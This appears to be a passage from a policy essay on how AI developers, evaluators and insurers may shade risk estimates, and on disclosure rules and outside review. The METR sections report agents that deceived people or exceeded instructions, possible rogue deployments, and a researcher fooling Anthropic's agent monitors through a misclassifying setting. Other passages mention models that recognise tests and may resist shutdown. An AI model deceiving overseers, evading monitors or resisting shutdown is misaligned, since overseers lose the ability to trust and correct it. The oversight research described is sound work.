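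Publishers may also behave differently once they have passed a threshold. Regulators count how often a bank's trading losses exceed its reported limit during a year. A bank with four or fewer of these breaches is in the "green" zone. At five, it enters the "yellow" zone, where it faces closer scrutiny and may need more capital. A bank that already expects to be in the yellow zone has less reason to avoid a few more breaches.

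Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. Those heading for the yellow zone averaged 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for those expecting to stay in the green. Among banks close to the line, the averages were 2.48 and 0.50. A bank with a poor model would have many breaches both before and after, so the difference isn't all due to incentives. The yellow group also had only 24 cases.

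### Rewritten thresholds

A publisher that can't get its number to meet a standard may be able to loosen the standard. Feynman described NASA doing this with the turbine blades in the shuttle's engines. NASA's original rule was to test two sample engines for twice as long as it planned to use an engine. It then applied the rule to separate parts instead of whole engines. After some blades cracked, it limited the blades to the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest crack, with no safety margin. Finally, it counted only a complete break as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

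Each change to the standards had a plausible argument behind it. For example, a crack takes time to grow, so inspecting the blades between flights might have been enough. Feynman thought the standards were being changed to keep to the launch schedule, because engineers couldn't meet the original ones in time. A series of changes that all loosen the rules is stronger evidence of shading than any single change, since honest corrections should sometimes make a rule stricter.

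Between February and August, Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research. The old threshold was met if a model could stand in for an entry-level researcher, and the new one if AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress. According to thezvi, the new definitions are more detailed, and the one for automated research is harder to understand but acceptable.

The change has a good innocent explanation, since a model might do everything a junior researcher does without speeding up research much, if progress depends mainly on computing power or good ideas. The pace of progress is more closely tied to the danger, and a detailed definition can leave less room for convenient interpretations. But by the time the company relied on the new test, results on the old test were no longer reassuring, and a publisher with a stake in the estimate would also want a change at that point.

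Thezvi is more concerned about the new threshold for novel biological weapons. It depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts, so a model that helped an attacker in some other way might not cross it. Thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, because otherwise they would never dare make strict ones. But he thinks they should need much stronger reasons than they do now, especially when a new model is about to cross the threshold.

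The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety policies of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, written for SaferAI, an organisation that rates such policies. Some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear reason. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company lists and explains its changes. Several developers also measure risk relative to their competitors, so the whole industry could relax its standards without any one company appearing to.

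A simple check is to apply the old rule to the new model. If the result is the same under both rules, the rewording did not matter for that decision. If the model passes only under the new rule, the publisher should have to show that it decided on the change before seeing the result. A developer could make this check easy by reporting both results for a year after each revision.

### Which methods work now

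Outsiders can already compare old and new versions of published rules. Most of the other methods need data that publishers have but don't release, or numbers that they haven't produced:

| Method | Developers | Evaluators | Insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Not for catastrophes. For precursors, developers would have to publish expected rates and full counts | Not yet. Few evaluators publish probabilities that anyone can score | Possible for common claims. Insurers would have to release loss forecasts and claims for each type of AI cover |
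| Different stakes | Partly, where an evaluator reviews a developer's rating. Numbers for the same event and period are missing, though a forecasting panel could supply some | Not yet. Evaluators with different funders would have to assess the same model separately | Partly, by comparing quotes for the same customer. Each insurer's loading is missing |
| Public and private estimates | Only when private documents come out. Staff estimates are missing | Not yet. Drafts from before the developer's comments are missing | Not yet. Internal loss estimates are missing |
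| Lopsided costs | No. There are too few ratings, and most are in words | No. There are too few numerical forecasts | Possible for older kinds of cover. AI cover needs years of forecasts and claims |
| Clustering | Not yet. Complete test results, including repeated and abandoned tests, are missing | Not yet. Results that evaluators didn't publish are missing | Not yet. Scores from customers who failed an insurer's audit are missing |
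| Rewritten thresholds | Yes, for published safety policies | Yes, where evaluators publish their standards | Yes, for published audit standards and policy wordings. Many contracts are private |

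## What disclosure rules require and what disclosure does

One remedy for shading is to make publishers release the information outsiders need to check their estimates. A rule can require a publisher to reveal its stake, its estimate and the method behind it, or the underlying evidence. For an AI developer, that could mean stating how much it earns from a model, publishing a risk estimate of 0.5% with the calculation, or releasing the records of its safety tests.

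Someone who knows only the publisher's financial stake still has to guess how far it moved the number. Readers can check a published estimate against later events, and they can use disclosed evidence to make their own estimate.

### The coin-jar experiment

Disclosing the stake is the usual remedy. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) calls it the one constant across policies on conflicts of interest. But a well-known experiment suggests that disclosure can make the problem worse.

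Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of six jars of coins, worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title gives the details. Some of the 147 students were advisers, who examined each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. The others were estimators, who read an adviser's suggestion and then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

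An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a larger error, and nothing for a guess more than $5 off. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale, so they wanted their estimators to be right. The other advisers had a conflict of interest, because they earned $1 if the estimator guessed at least 50 cents too high, rising to $5.50 if the guess was more than $5 too high. For about half of these advisers, a note in large type under the adviser's suggestion told the estimator that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was.

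| Average per jar (true average $18.16) | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

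Advisers with a conflict of interest inflated their advice, and they inflated it more when estimators knew about the conflict. Disclosure made estimators more sceptical, and their guesses averaged $6.02 below the advice with disclosure, compared with $3.35 below it without. But this discount grew by only $2.67, while the advice rose by $4.00.

The estimators' average error rose by 30%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Their earnings fell by about a fifth and the advisers' earnings rose by about a quarter, although the evidence for those two changes is weaker.

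The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so the inflated advice happened to raise the average towards the true value. Individual guesses were still worse, apparently because they were more scattered.

### Why the warning failed

The estimators never saw the advisers' instructions, so they learned from the note the direction of the advisers' stake but not its size. They also had to guess how much a typical student would bias advice for a few dollars. Cain adds that people often think of a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie, and so overlook advisers who convince themselves that a convenient answer is right.

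Readers find it hard to ignore a number even when they know it is worthless. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States. Each first saw a suggested answer 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion was random, and others that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. Their answers followed the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

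Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice, or because misleading someone who has been warned feels fairer. In the earlier model of sceptical readers, publishers shade their numbers less when readers discount them, but those publishers lose something by being inaccurate. The coin-jar advisers lost nothing by being inaccurate, and their pay rose until the guess was more than $5 too high. To reach that point, an adviser had to inflate the advice enough to offset the estimator's likely discount. The experiment is therefore a better guide to publishers who lose little by being wrong.

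### Later evidence on disclosing a stake

A follow-up with 261 people made the task more realistic. Estimators guessed the prices of four houses from detailed descriptions, kept the same adviser throughout, and learned some of the true prices along the way. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000. Those with a conflict suggested $236,000 when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting.

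Disclosure may worsen advice more reliably than it harms the people who receive it. In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated the work in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). A database of replications lists the attempt as successful, but Sah, like the original researchers, found little or no evidence that disclosure changed the size or accuracy of advisees' estimates.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2021) ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

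The evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed too. Deck and Tracy cite studies of laws that require drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors. After Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions fell for both branded and generic versions, so doctors weren't simply switching to cheaper drugs. A federal law had little effect on average payments but concentrated them on fewer doctors. In states that published the payments, they fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

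In the coin-jar and house experiments, the researchers assigned the advisers' conflicts of interest. Real advisers can sometimes avoid a conflict, and disclosure gives them a reason to do so if readers trust advisers who have nothing to declare. METR, for example, can refuse developers' money and say so. A developer can't give up its stake in its own product, and readers already know about that stake. Disclosure is more informative from evaluators, because their fees, donors and shareholdings are harder to see.

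### What the AI rules require

California, New York and the European Union have all written rules about how developers of the most advanced models should report catastrophic risks.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier AI developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, these developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risk from using their models internally.

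The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk is material.

New York's RAISE Act has much the same reporting requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to tell the state who owns them. A private company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a listed company must list only owners of 50% or more and may have none to report. Neither state's reporting requirements cover what a developer pays its evaluators.

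The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers who follow it to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each major risk. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the European Union's binding AI Act. The estimates may be in words. The code's examples include "moderate", "probability: unlikely" and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

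| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Begins January 1, 2027 | Voluntary route to complying with the AI Act |
| Probability | Not required | Not required | Required, but words are enough |
| Outside evaluation | Developer reports its extent | Developer reports its extent | Required, with exceptions |
| What the public receives | Summary of assessments and results | Summary of assessments and results | High-level summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
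| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

So none of them requires a number for the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic's "very low" would be an acceptable format under all three.

The code does require a forecast that outsiders could score. Developers must estimate, for each risk they have divided into levels, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level their models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Developers give these forecasts to the EU's AI Office, and their public summaries may leave them out. If developers published the forecasts in full, readers could start checking them within a few years, without waiting for a catastrophe.

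These rules seem to have affected what developers publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) released its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its safety practices fit SB 53 and the EU code.

### Penalties for a misleading estimate

Both state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. This should deter a developer from publishing 0.1% if its internal documents put the risk at 2%. But a regulator would struggle to prove that "very low" was false, so a developer that wants to understate the risk has another reason to use words instead of a number. An honest developer has less to fear from giving a number, because the good-faith exception should protect it.

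Someone also has to discover the violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. SB 53 does protect employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and they are the people most likely to know that a published rating contradicts a private one.

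Developers can also face penalties for breaking their own safety policies, but they write those policies themselves. When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers on how well they defined the risk they would accept, none reached 25%. Because the policies relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" rather than defined limits, it is hard to catch a company breaking them.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.002% for one that earns $50 billion. New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million and $30 million, before the law took effect (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers, according to The Next Web. If fined 3% of turnover, the company with $50 billion in revenue would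 owe $1.5 billion.

A penalty raises *k*, the cost of inaccuracy in the formula for shading, only if the regulator can show that the published estimate was wrong or misleading. Larger fines would therefore raise *k* more if developers also had to publish numbers.

### How rating agencies report their records

American rules also let credit rating agencies use labels, but the Securities and Exchange Commission requires each registered agency to publish every year how its past ratings turned out. For each type of bond and each grade, the agency reports the shares that defaulted or moved to another grade over one, three and ten years. It must also publish the histories of individual ratings, so outsiders can do their own calculations.

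If 2% of one agency's BBB bonds default within three years and 4% of another's do, readers can tell that the two agencies use the label differently. The tables also count withdrawn ratings, so an agency can't improve its record by dropping a bond shortly before it defaults.

AI developers could report how often the events they call "very unlikely" happen, provided those events are common enough to count. Suppose a developer applied the label to 100 possible safety failures over the next six months, and 12 of them happened. If the failures were largely independent, readers could infer that the developer's "very unlikely" meant somewhere between about 7 and 20%. This would be the first evidence of how the developer uses the phrase, though it would not settle what the phrase means when applied to a catastrophe.

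A record is only useful if new cases resemble old ones. Before the financial crisis, the leading rating agencies had decades of results for corporate bonds, but these were a poor guide to CDOs backed by risky mortgages, a fairly new product. A developer's record could go out of date even faster, since a new model may fail in ways that the last one couldn't.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

A stock-market prospectus is a special case, because the law rewards companies for mentioning every danger. American investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out an important fact, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But they have little to sue over if the prospectus warns of a disaster that never happens.

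Suppose leaving out a warning about a risk would cost a company $5 billion in lawsuits if the disaster occurred, and including it would cost $100,000 by making investors less enthusiastic. The company should include the warning if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 1 in 50,000. Investors will then read the same warning whether the company believes the chance is 1 in 40,000 or 1 in 4.

Adding a probability would mostly create trouble for the company. If it published 1% and a lawyer later found an internal email with a figure of 5%, the email could become evidence in a lawsuit. American law protects many corporate forecasts from such suits, but not those made in an initial public offering.

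In its prospectus of September 2026, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). It also warned that its models might resist being shut down or conceal information. Risk factors filled about 80 of the 261 main pages, compared with 38 of 277 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. None of the warnings quoted in the article includes a probability. The article's only probability comes from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

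A month earlier, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by its models "low". As with Amodei's 25% forecast, the rating and the prospectus warning can both be honest, because the rating covered only models that existed in July, while investors are also buying a share in whatever the company builds later. Leaving the warning out of the prospectus could have led to lawsuits, so the difference in tone is not evidence that Anthropic changed its mind in September.

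In the prospectus, Anthropic said that models may know when the company is testing them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Its August rating relied heavily on the claim that its models were unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence for that claim. The two statements are compatible, but an evaluator could reasonably ask how much the limitation affected the rating.

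The prospectus also describes Anthropic's financial interest more plainly than a risk report is required to. The company told investors that new models increase customers' usage, and therefore its revenue, and that frequent releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

### The case for publishing the evidence

Cotra argues that outsiders should be able to read an evaluator's report and reach their own conclusions. They would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie about what it found, but not its judgment on difficult scientific questions. Cotra also thinks the science of measuring whether humans might lose control of AI is too young for evaluators just to verify companies' claims, so evaluators should investigate the important questions themselves.

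Developers would benefit from this too. Competitors find it legally and socially awkward to share safety methods privately, so they learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, which often leave out the practical details. A catastrophe would harm scientists outside the industry as much as anyone, but they have less to gain from faster progress than developers' employees do.

Examining the jars would have helped the coin-jar estimators more than the note disclosing the adviser's conflict did, because they would have depended less on the adviser. They could still have been wrong. Advisers who had no conflict and did examine the jars valued one containing $27.06 at an average of $18.39.

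Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some evidence. A full record of a biological weapons test might help an attacker, and details of a training method might help a competitor. SB 53 lets developers remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Even METR withheld its prompts and code when it published an investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Cotra, who worked on the report, still thinks a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as she could.

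Redactions can mislead readers in the same way as ratings shopping. Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests and three give alarming results. If it can find a reason to withhold those three, the public will see only the seven reassuring results. A reader who knows that three results are missing can work out that the true share of alarming results is between 0 and 30%. A rule that made developers state how many results they had withheld would therefore be useful even if it revealed nothing else about those results.

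The EU code partly addresses this problem by giving the regulator more information than the public gets. The AI Office receives a full report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. For every relevant test, the report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of what the testers entered and how the model responded. Random selection stops the developer from picking flattering examples, but if a model misbehaves in 1% of its responses, five samples have only about a 5% chance of including a case. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would need about 300 to raise that chance to 95%.

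Disclosure also needs people to read the reports. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code recommended that the AI Office expand its safety unit to 100 staff. They expected the rules to apply to between 5 and 15 developers. If each released four models a year, the 100 staff would have 20 to 60 full reports to examine annually, plus any updates.

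## Outside review and who appoints the reviewer

With disclosure, the publisher still makes the estimate. The alternative is third-party estimation, in which the estimate comes from someone who doesn't gain from its value and wasn't hired by anyone who does. Most outside reviewers don't meet the second condition, because the company under review hires them. The best evidence on what changes when someone else hires the reviewer comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

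### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, an audit firm can't serve the same plant for more than three years in a row and can lose its certification for filing false reports.

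Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for audits that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers and the regulator picked 233 of 473 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The trial covered the audits for 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

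- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they weren't competing for the work.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

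Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, whose auditors had no idea this could happen. Comparing the two sets of readings shows how often auditors passed a plant that should have failed:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
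| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit (75 to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checkers' dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The reported dust readings also clearly cluster at a threshold. Re-checks found that 59% of dust readings at plants under the old system were over the limit, which rules out the innocent explanation that plants cleaned up just enough to pass.

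The improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules.

The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, plants under it polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants under the old system. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it. Most of the reduction came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It seldom threatened to close plants slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off power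 in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

### Which parts mattered, and which would carry over to AI

The trial can't show which of the four changes caused the improvement, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when accuracy pay began, which hints that the pay helped, but the researchers didn't randomise that change, so something else in the second year could have contributed. Auditors who had recently faced a re-check also became more accurate at plants still under the old system, which suggests that they had started to worry about re-checks there.

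The earlier formula for shading, *q* = *p* − *g*/(2*k*), helps explain why the changes work better together. Random assignment and central payment reduce *g*, the auditor's gain from a low number. Re-checks and accuracy pay raise *k*, the penalty for being wrong. If one pair of changes halves *g* and the other doubles *k*, the shading falls by three quarters. Without re-checks, a plant could restore *g* with a bribe, and re-checks would do less if plants could still reward auditors known for leniency by hiring them. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that higher fees alone would have helped, since auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings.

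The reform is harder to apply to AI risk estimates than to smoke and waste water. A second team can't measure whether the chance of a catastrophe was really 0.5% the way it can re-measure the dust from a chimney a week later. Re-checks would have to cover the estimate's premises, such as whether a safety filter was running or how often a monitoring system missed a planted attack.

The small number of leading AI developers is also a problem. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and 42 audit firms in the first year, so an auditor who annoyed one plant could expect to work mostly for others. An evaluator that criticises a leading AI developer will probably work with it again soon. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this learning takes a long time, as in financial auditing, although a longer assignment gives the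 two sides more time to become friendly.

The regulator's powers mattered too. Plants cut their pollution because an accurate report could lead to a closure notice. In a country where nobody can act on a high risk estimate, an honest reviewer might improve the published number without making the developer more careful. The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

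### Agreeing with a rating and rejecting the argument for it

No AI developer has yet faced a reviewer chosen at random and paid from a pool, but several have let outsiders examine their claims. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February rating of the risk from automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that rating.

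Those findings concern different questions. Suppose a staff survey would look reassuring 95% of the time if a model can't do a researcher's job, and 70% of the time if it can. A reassuring survey then favours "can't" by a factor of less than 1.4, which would raise someone's probability that the model can't do the job from 50% to only 58%. If a better test would look reassuring 95% of the time if the model can't do the job and 5% of the time if it can, a reassuring result would raise that probability from 50% to 95%. Someone who has seen the better test's result can agree with a rating based on the survey and still call the argument for it weak.

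METR mainly objected to the survey. It thought the sample was too small, the questions poorly worded and the answers too coarse, and its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer out of 16 as a negative, which made the evidence look slightly more complete and reassuring than it was. METR added that the argument had left out the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of it.

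METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. Anthropic had none of that evidence when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement therefore supports the rating of this one model in hindsight, but its criticism also applies to the next model if Anthropic uses the same method.

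In an updated review covering Anthropic's planned changes to the report, METR still found the argument inadequate. It advises readers to rely on the review of the original. This precaution is useful because, if a reviewer published only its opinion of the corrected text, a developer could submit a careless draft, fix whatever the reviewer caught and show the public a clean result.

Outside review was sometimes favorable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which drew on an unredacted copy, found the report's evidence "generally clearly represented". METR (2026) reviewed the report's revisions in the same way, covering the February 11 and March 3 versions separately.

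### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In these reviews, METR responded to a case the developer had written. For its first Frontier Risk Report, also published in May 2026, METR chose the question and made its own assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff used AI agents. The four companies also answered a detailed questionnaire that METR designed.

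METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the work for donors, it reached three conclusions:

- The agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment.
- They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.
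- More robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

The evidence included six sets of standard tests, eight open-ended challenges and a collection of incidents, some of which the companies had reported privately. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the job or make it look finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

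In another part of the work, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one flaw: changing a single setting made the software misclassify an agent's activity, which was then much less likely to be monitored. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

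The exercise also led METR to a reassuring conclusion, that current models would find it very hard to do what its researcher did. An AI model has to work out a plan like this in written reasoning, which the company can also monitor. If the monitors had read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately.

METR gave no percentages, and "plausibly" is as hard to score as "very low". Its second conclusion is easier to test, because a company could let a staff team set up a hidden group of agents and see whether investigators found it. The report also covers a company's models over a period instead of one model on its release date. This suits the risk better, since a developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it.

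METR could study only what the four companies agreed to show it, and its findings don't extend to other developers, such as xAI. The terms of access also mattered in a later investigation. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After asking for more complete records, they spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, but they still could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

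### Four ways to organise outside review

Researchers have proposed several permanent arrangements for outside review. Under any of them, someone has to choose the reviewer, pay for the work, and decide what the reviewer sees and what the public reads. A developer that keeps just one of these powers can still influence the result.

| Design | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | Who controls publication |
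|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification organisations | A fund administrator | Developers, through compulsory fees | What the review needs, with an arbitrator for disputes | Fixed rules set out who receives what |
| Frontier AI auditing | Left open, with standard terms to prevent shopping | Left open, with a search for alternatives to payment by the developer | More private information at higher levels of assurance | Auditor and developer may publish a summary |
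| Embedded assessments | Developer and evaluator agree | Depends on the evaluator | Roughly what the developer's own risk staff see | Evaluator, with a narrow right for the developer to redact |
| Government institutes | Government | Mostly taxpayers | So far, mostly what developers agree to share | Government |

Verification organisations come closest to the Gujarat reform. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an oversight body should license reviewers, while a separately governed fund collects fees from developers and assigns the work. A developer could object to a reviewer with a documented conflict of interest or the wrong qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would pay for each completed stage, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more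 faults. It would also keep a reserve for repeat reviews, which neither the developers nor the original reviewer could block.

The fund would choose reviewers partly by expertise, so the assignment would be less random than in Gujarat. Much would also depend on who ran the fund. Kalkar and colleagues also explain why the fees should be compulsory. Meta finances its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms, through a trust that initially received $130 million to cover six years. Meta can't simply dismiss a board member, but the board needs further payments from Meta to survive.

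The people making this proposal could benefit from it. They work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote independent evaluation, and they want reviews to cover everyday products as well as the most advanced models, which would create far more work for evaluators. But the Gujarat evidence supports separating payment for a review from the choice of reviewer, so readers can judge that argument without having to trust the people making it.

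*Frontier AI auditing*, a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, focuses on how much confidence a review deserves and defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Publishing the level would help readers distinguish a review based on a week of questioning a chatbot from one based on months of work with internal records. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when their assumptions stop holding, and they want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

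**Embedded assessments** give evaluators something like an employee's access, usually at the developer's offices. American regulators already station at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant and keep staff permanently at the largest banks. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments of AI developers, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

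However, Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could reassure nervous developers by letting them withdraw before publication. This would bring back ratings shopping, because developers could withdraw from reviews that went badly. At a minimum, the evaluator should be free to announce that the review began and that the developer ended it.

Serious concerns also need to reach someone who can act on them. Charnock and colleagues would send them to the board or to another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. An oversight body with the right to order an outside review could decide when one happens, instead of leaving the timing to management. But outsiders would need to know when it had considered a review and decided against one. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether there had been no serious concerns or the body had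 chosen not to order a review.

Government institutes may have an advantage over private evaluators because a government can pass laws that compel access. As long as they still rely on developers' cooperation, they face some of the same pressure.

New laws make it harder for developers to avoid review, but most still let them choose the reviewer. According to Kalkar and colleagues, California passed a law in September 2026 to certify verification organisations, but it doesn't require any developer to use one. Illinois will require large developers to have an annual outside audit from 2028. The auditor must be competent and financially independent, but the law requires the developer to "retain" the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require reviews every six months by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce.

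### Too few reviewers

Compulsory reviews would need a lot of skilled people. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took about 27 person-weeks (the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks) to answer one main question. If ten developers each had two reviews a year and each review covered ten questions of that size, the work would occupy about 120 people full-time. Only a few hundred people in the world do this kind of work, and many of them couldn't review a given developer because they used to work there or own its shares.

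The shortage also affects quality control. Engineering colleges in Gujarat could re-check auditors' work without competing for their clients, but in AI, the only people qualified to repeat METR's work may be its competitors, its friends or the developer's own staff.

One way round this is to test reviewers on problems whose answers are already known. Kalkar and colleagues recommend hiding simulated cases in a reviewer's ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do. For example, an oversight body could have a developer switch off part of a monitoring system, then check whether the reviewer noticed. A reviewer that finds only half of such faults has a 3% chance of finding all five in a set of five. Such tests would show whether a reviewer could find the kind of fault on which an estimate of a catastrophe's probability depends, but not whether the estimate itself was right.

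### Secrecy

Developers worry that reviewers will leak valuable methods or leave for a competitor. Other industries manage these risks with locked rooms, company laptops and waiting periods before an inspector can take certain jobs. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer and can't take a copy. Having reviewers work on site may be safer for the developer than sending them the same material over the internet.

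A developer's worry about what an honest reviewer might find is hard to ease, because a critical AI review could become evidence in a lawsuit. A court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While reviews are voluntary, a careless developer can refuse one and avoid the risk that a careful developer takes by agreeing. This is a good argument for making reviews compulsory for every large developer, which would remove the advantage of refusing.

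Reviewers also need a way to respond when a developer withholds evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would let them report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result. Under a pass-or-fail system, a developer might escape a failing grade by hiding the worst records. Hiding them would help the developer much less if "insufficient evidence" blocked a release or a government contract just as a failure would.

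### Political pressure and shared leanings

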